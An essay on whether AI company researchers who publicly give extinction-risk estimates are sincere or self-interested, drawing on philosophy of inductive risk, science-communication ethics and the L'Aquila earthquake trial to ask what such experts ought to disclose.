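When Hubinger posted that the risk of extinction was above 10%, Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took his post for either a disastrous slip or deliberate "fear marketing". Cal Newport, a computer scientist, instead took the warnings at face value and was appalled that the people giving them were still building the technology.

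### What each charge would need to be true

The marketing charge is true only if the warning was likely to help Anthropic and that was why its staff gave it. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Frightened politicians might also pass rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't, as one of Newport's readers suspected. Another reader replied that AI already costs so much to develop that rules would hardly raise the barrier to entry.

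But the post was an odd way to promote Anthropic. Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which prospective investors would not want to hear. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI companies, had called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. An alarming post from inside the company was likely to help both campaigns. Newport himself thinks the companies are acting "outside market interest".

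Money can also push an employee to play down the danger. Someone who owns shares in an AI company would like to believe that AI is enormously powerful and that his employer can control it. Hubinger's post supports the first belief but undermines the second, so it is hard to explain by greed alone.

Newport's own charge needs different premises. It holds only if the staff's work makes extinction more likely, and if either leaving would reduce the danger or taking part is wrong even when leaving would change nothing. Newport also writes that the staff declared they had no interest in stopping, but neither of the posts he quotes from current staff contains such a declaration.

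Goedecke, an outsider who has followed these researchers for years, says they usually reply that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, people who care about safety may be obliged to build it first. Many of them also believe that the first superintelligence would stop everyone else from building another, so coming second would be worthless. On this view, a careful researcher who resigns leaves the race to less careful people.

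The financial stake of Anthropic's staff is a better reason to distrust them when they say "it's safer if we build it" than when they say "it might kill everyone". Suppose the risk of extinction is 12% if Anthropic builds AI and 15% if it doesn't. Then its staff should stay. But if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, the risk without it might be only 10%, and the same staff should leave. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic reduces the risk or how much it adds by hurrying its rivals, and the staff's salaries depend on Anthropic lowering the risk overall.

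Every company in the race can also give the same reply. If they all rely on it, they could all keep going even though each would rather stop. So it is a better argument for an agreement to slow down together, which Coxon wanted, than for carrying on. A researcher who stays for this reason should at least say whether he would support such an agreement.

Newport asks only that the companies stop developing agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks this would cost them almost no revenue, though he gives no figures. He also assumes that Hubinger had such agents in mind, but Hubinger had named a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. Newport doubts that these agents could ever become superintelligent, but he can accuse the staff of ignoring their own belief without sharing it.

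### Sincere speakers and sound claims

Both charges are about the speakers, and neither shows how dangerous AI is. People can be right or wrong about a danger whether or not they are hypocrites. Goedecke, for example, trusts the researchers' sincerity but not their conclusion. Gold's complaint that the 10% has no evidence behind it would be just as strong if nobody at Anthropic owned shares.

A speaker's motives matter more when nobody can check the claim. If an astronomer owned shares in a company that deflects asteroids, other astronomers could repeat her calculation and ignore her shares. Hubinger's number is a judgement that others can't check this way, so listeners have good reason to ask what might have influenced him.

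### How much evidence is enough to speak

An expert with no stake would still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to speak. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't decide this without moral values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to judge whether it is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this chance of error inductive risk.

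In a simple version, *F* is the harm of a false alarm, *M* is the harm of a missed warning and *p* is the probability of the danger. Warning people does less expected harm than staying silent when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed warning is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an expert should speak up at any probability above 1%. If it is only nine times as bad, she should wait until the probability is above 10%.

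Suppose two AI researchers on television both put the risk of extinction at 2%. One thinks a missed warning would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so she says we are in serious danger. The other fears that alarm would delay cures for disease, so he tells viewers not to worry. The audience will think they disagree about AI, when they disagree only about which mistake is worse.

They could both say "2%" and let viewers draw their own conclusions. Rudner answered a similar objection by arguing that a scientist who states a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had faults but still concludes that scientists who advise on policy have to make value judgements. Rudner has a point about extinction estimates. If a researcher's unease would fit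 any number from 2% to 20%, she has to pick one, and if she dreads giving false reassurance, she will tend to pick a high one.

Values can also affect the evidence before the public hears about it. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. The study used 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Some scientists concluded that low doses were harmless, while others thought the study was too small to tell. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

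Safety tests of AI models can have the same weakness. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, 50 independent attempts will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.605). A researcher who says on television that tests found nothing should also say how rare a fault the tests could have detected.

Douglas also argues that values may decide how much evidence a person demands, but that wanting or dreading something is never evidence that it is true. An expert who believes the risk is 1% can call that intolerable, but the horror of extinction doesn't justify her saying 10%.

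Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that. A journalist could ask AI researchers the same questions about extinction. Hubinger told the public how large he thinks the risk is, but not how large it would have to be before Anthropic should stop.

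### John's case against openness and sincerity

The philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have a basic duty to tell people what they really believe and how sure they are, though most people would expect this of an honest expert. His argument in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) starts from how laypeople learn from experts. As Figdor (2023) explains it in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, a layperson trusts that scientific institutions put out only claims that meet scientific standards, and that such claims deserve her belief. Her trust doesn't depend on what the individual scientist privately thinks. On this view, a climate scientist may report a consensus that he personally doubts, but he should not announce an alarming result that nobody has reviewed, even if he firmly believes it.

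John thinks openness can backfire because many people have a naive picture of how science works. In 2009, emails between climate scientists became public, and one mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) reports that a closer look showed nothing like fraud, but that the emails seemed damning to outsiders. John would therefore let experts leave out complications, or even sound more precise than they can justify, if this leads people to well-supported beliefs. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading.

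He forbids "wishful speaking", which *An ethical obligation to ignore the unreliable* (2019) describes as endorsing an unreliable conclusion because of what will happen if listeners believe it. A researcher who exaggerates the risk on television to bring about a ban is speaking wishfully, and so is one who calls AI safe to protect a share sale.

Hubinger was probably sincere when he gave his 10% estimate of extinction risk, but it fails John's rule because AI researchers have no agreed standard for such estimates to meet. Under that rule, a researcher speaking as a scientist should probably report that researchers disagree, and offer her own number only as a private opinion. This conflicts with the view that experts who withhold their number deceive the public.

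Well-leading would be a poor strategy for AI companies. Moore points out that it works only if the audience already trusts the experts and doesn't know they are doing it. He compares it to doctors hiding cancer diagnoses from patients, which 90% of doctors in a 1961 survey said they would choose to do. Neither condition holds, since many people already suspect Anthropic of manipulating them and its staff argue about extinction on X.

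Moore would rather rely on "trust proxies", people who watch the experts on everyone else's behalf. AIDS activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people with less time trusted the activists' judgement. METR or a parliamentary committee could do this for AI, if the companies let them see and publish enough.

### Advising and advocating

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies how scientists advise governments, reserves his criticism in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* for the "stealth issue advocate", who presents advocacy as science. He also describes four roles that experts can play openly. A pure scientist stays out of policy, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker lays out the options. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate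 Debate?* notes that he values all four as long as scientists are open about which one they are playing.

4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* reports Pielke's view that scientists can only advocate or broker when uncertainty is high and people disagree about values. On this view, a researcher who gives a television presenter an estimate of extinction risk is doing one or the other, even if she looks like a science arbiter. If she wants a ban and gives only the figure "10%", she is a stealth advocate, which she could correct by saying that she wants the ban. To act as a broker, she would also have to set out the alternatives, including the ones she dislikes.

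The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* adds that an honest broker has no stake in the outcome. Everyone has a stake in whether humanity survives, so this must mean a special stake, such as shares or a career. That test rules out every Anthropic employee, LeCun (who founded an AI company), and any campaigner paid by donors who fear extinction. This may be why 4S says brokers are more often organisations than people.

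Pielke insists there are no other roles, which seems too strict. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% but has no idea what governments should do about it can honestly say both.

### False reassurance at L'Aquila

Tremors had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when the government's Major Risks Commission met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Science Chronicle (2016) reports that the scientists raised the possibility of a major earthquake without saying that one was certain. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, gave the public a much more reassuring message. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. According to IFLScience, a court found evidence that some victims had planned to leave their homes but changed their minds after hearing him.

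The meeting may have been held to reassure people. According to Rosen (2014), a wiretap implicated De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, in convening it as a "media move" to calm them. It also implicated him in planting the idea that the tremors were making the city safer by discharging energy.

| Court | Date | Six scientists | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court | October 2012 | guilty of manslaughter, six years in prison | the same |
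| Appeal court | 10 November 2014 | cleared | cleared over 16 deaths but not over 13 others; two years, suspended |
| Supreme Court of Cassation | 20 November 2015 | acquittal confirmed | conviction upheld |

The trial judge, Marco Billi, blamed the scientists for failing to analyse the threat properly and, according to Physics World, for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation". He rejected the view, common abroad, that Italy was punishing them for failing to predict an earthquake. The appeal judges cleared the six scientists but upheld part of the ruling against the official, De Bernardinis. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* quotes the prosecutor's complaint that this put all the blame on him and the civil protection service. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports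 that the Supreme Court upheld both results a year later.

The case shows that reassurance is not always cautious. At L'Aquila, "there's no danger" needed more evidence than "there's danger", because wasting a night outdoors is much less bad than dying in a collapsed house. Experts who are afraid of seeming alarmist may feel that reassurance needs less evidence. If officials spread the energy theory to calm people, without good evidence, that was also a clear example of wishful speaking.

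The courts convicted an official for what he told people and acquitted six scientists who had raised no public alarm, so the verdicts don't establish a duty to warn. The scientists may still have failed morally, since not every moral failure is a crime. But the earthquake doesn't prove that telling everyone to leave would have been right on the evidence available in March. If it had never come, the reassurance would have been just as badly founded, though probably nobody would have gone to court over it.

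The nearest parallel in AI would be a company spokesman who turned "the risk from present models is low" into "AI is safe". A researcher who knew that the first statement covered only today's models ought to correct him publicly. People in L'Aquila could have acted on a correction that same night by sleeping outside, but individuals can do little about superintelligence, so false reassurance about AI would do most of its harm by persuading governments not to act.

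Punishing experts can also silence them. Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* reports that international bodies feared the threat of prosecution would deter scientists from advising governments. Public anger at Hubinger could likewise deter his colleagues from speaking.

### What a speaker should disclose

The accounts by Rudner, Douglas, John and Pielke have fairly clear implications for what an AI researcher should tell viewers, although none of the four was writing about extinction estimates.

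| | Financial interest | Personal or company view | Policy she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive risk (Rudner, Douglas) | yes, if it affects which mistake would cost her more | yes, because people give a company's official finding more authority | at least which mistake she is more anxious to avoid |
| John | no basic duty, but it must not shape the claim | yes, if viewers would otherwise take her opinion for an established finding | no basic duty, but it must not shape the claim |
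| Pielke | yes, because it rules out the role of honest broker | yes, so that viewers know who is advising them | yes, or she is a stealth advocate |

An expert who says "I own shares in Anthropic" tells the public little unless she also indicates which way the shares might bias her. If she wants the government to adopt a ban, she could add that it would probably make her shares lose value. A researcher who opposes regulation should likewise say whether it would cost her employer money.

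The accounts conflict most directly over values. Douglas thinks scientists have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, argues that such value judgments shouldn't play a role when scientists address the public. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, is concerned with scientists who weigh those consequences by values their audience doesn't share. A television audience includes people who dread extinction and people who are waiting for a cure that AI might find, so no weighting would suit them all. The researcher can largely avoid this problem by telling viewers which error she would rather make, for example, "I'd rather frighten you needlessly than reassure you wrongly, so I lean towards the higher figure." Viewers who feel differently can then adjust her figure.

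John and Pielke also disagree about openness. In an article that mentions scientists' financial incentives, a philosopher writing for Bangor University argues that some kinds of openness reduce trust in science. That loss of trust is a serious harm when the finding is solid, for example if people refuse a good vaccine because the scientist who tested it disclosed a consulting fee. But an extinction estimate is not a solid finding, so a disclosure that lowers trust in it probably helps viewers, as an honest caveat would.
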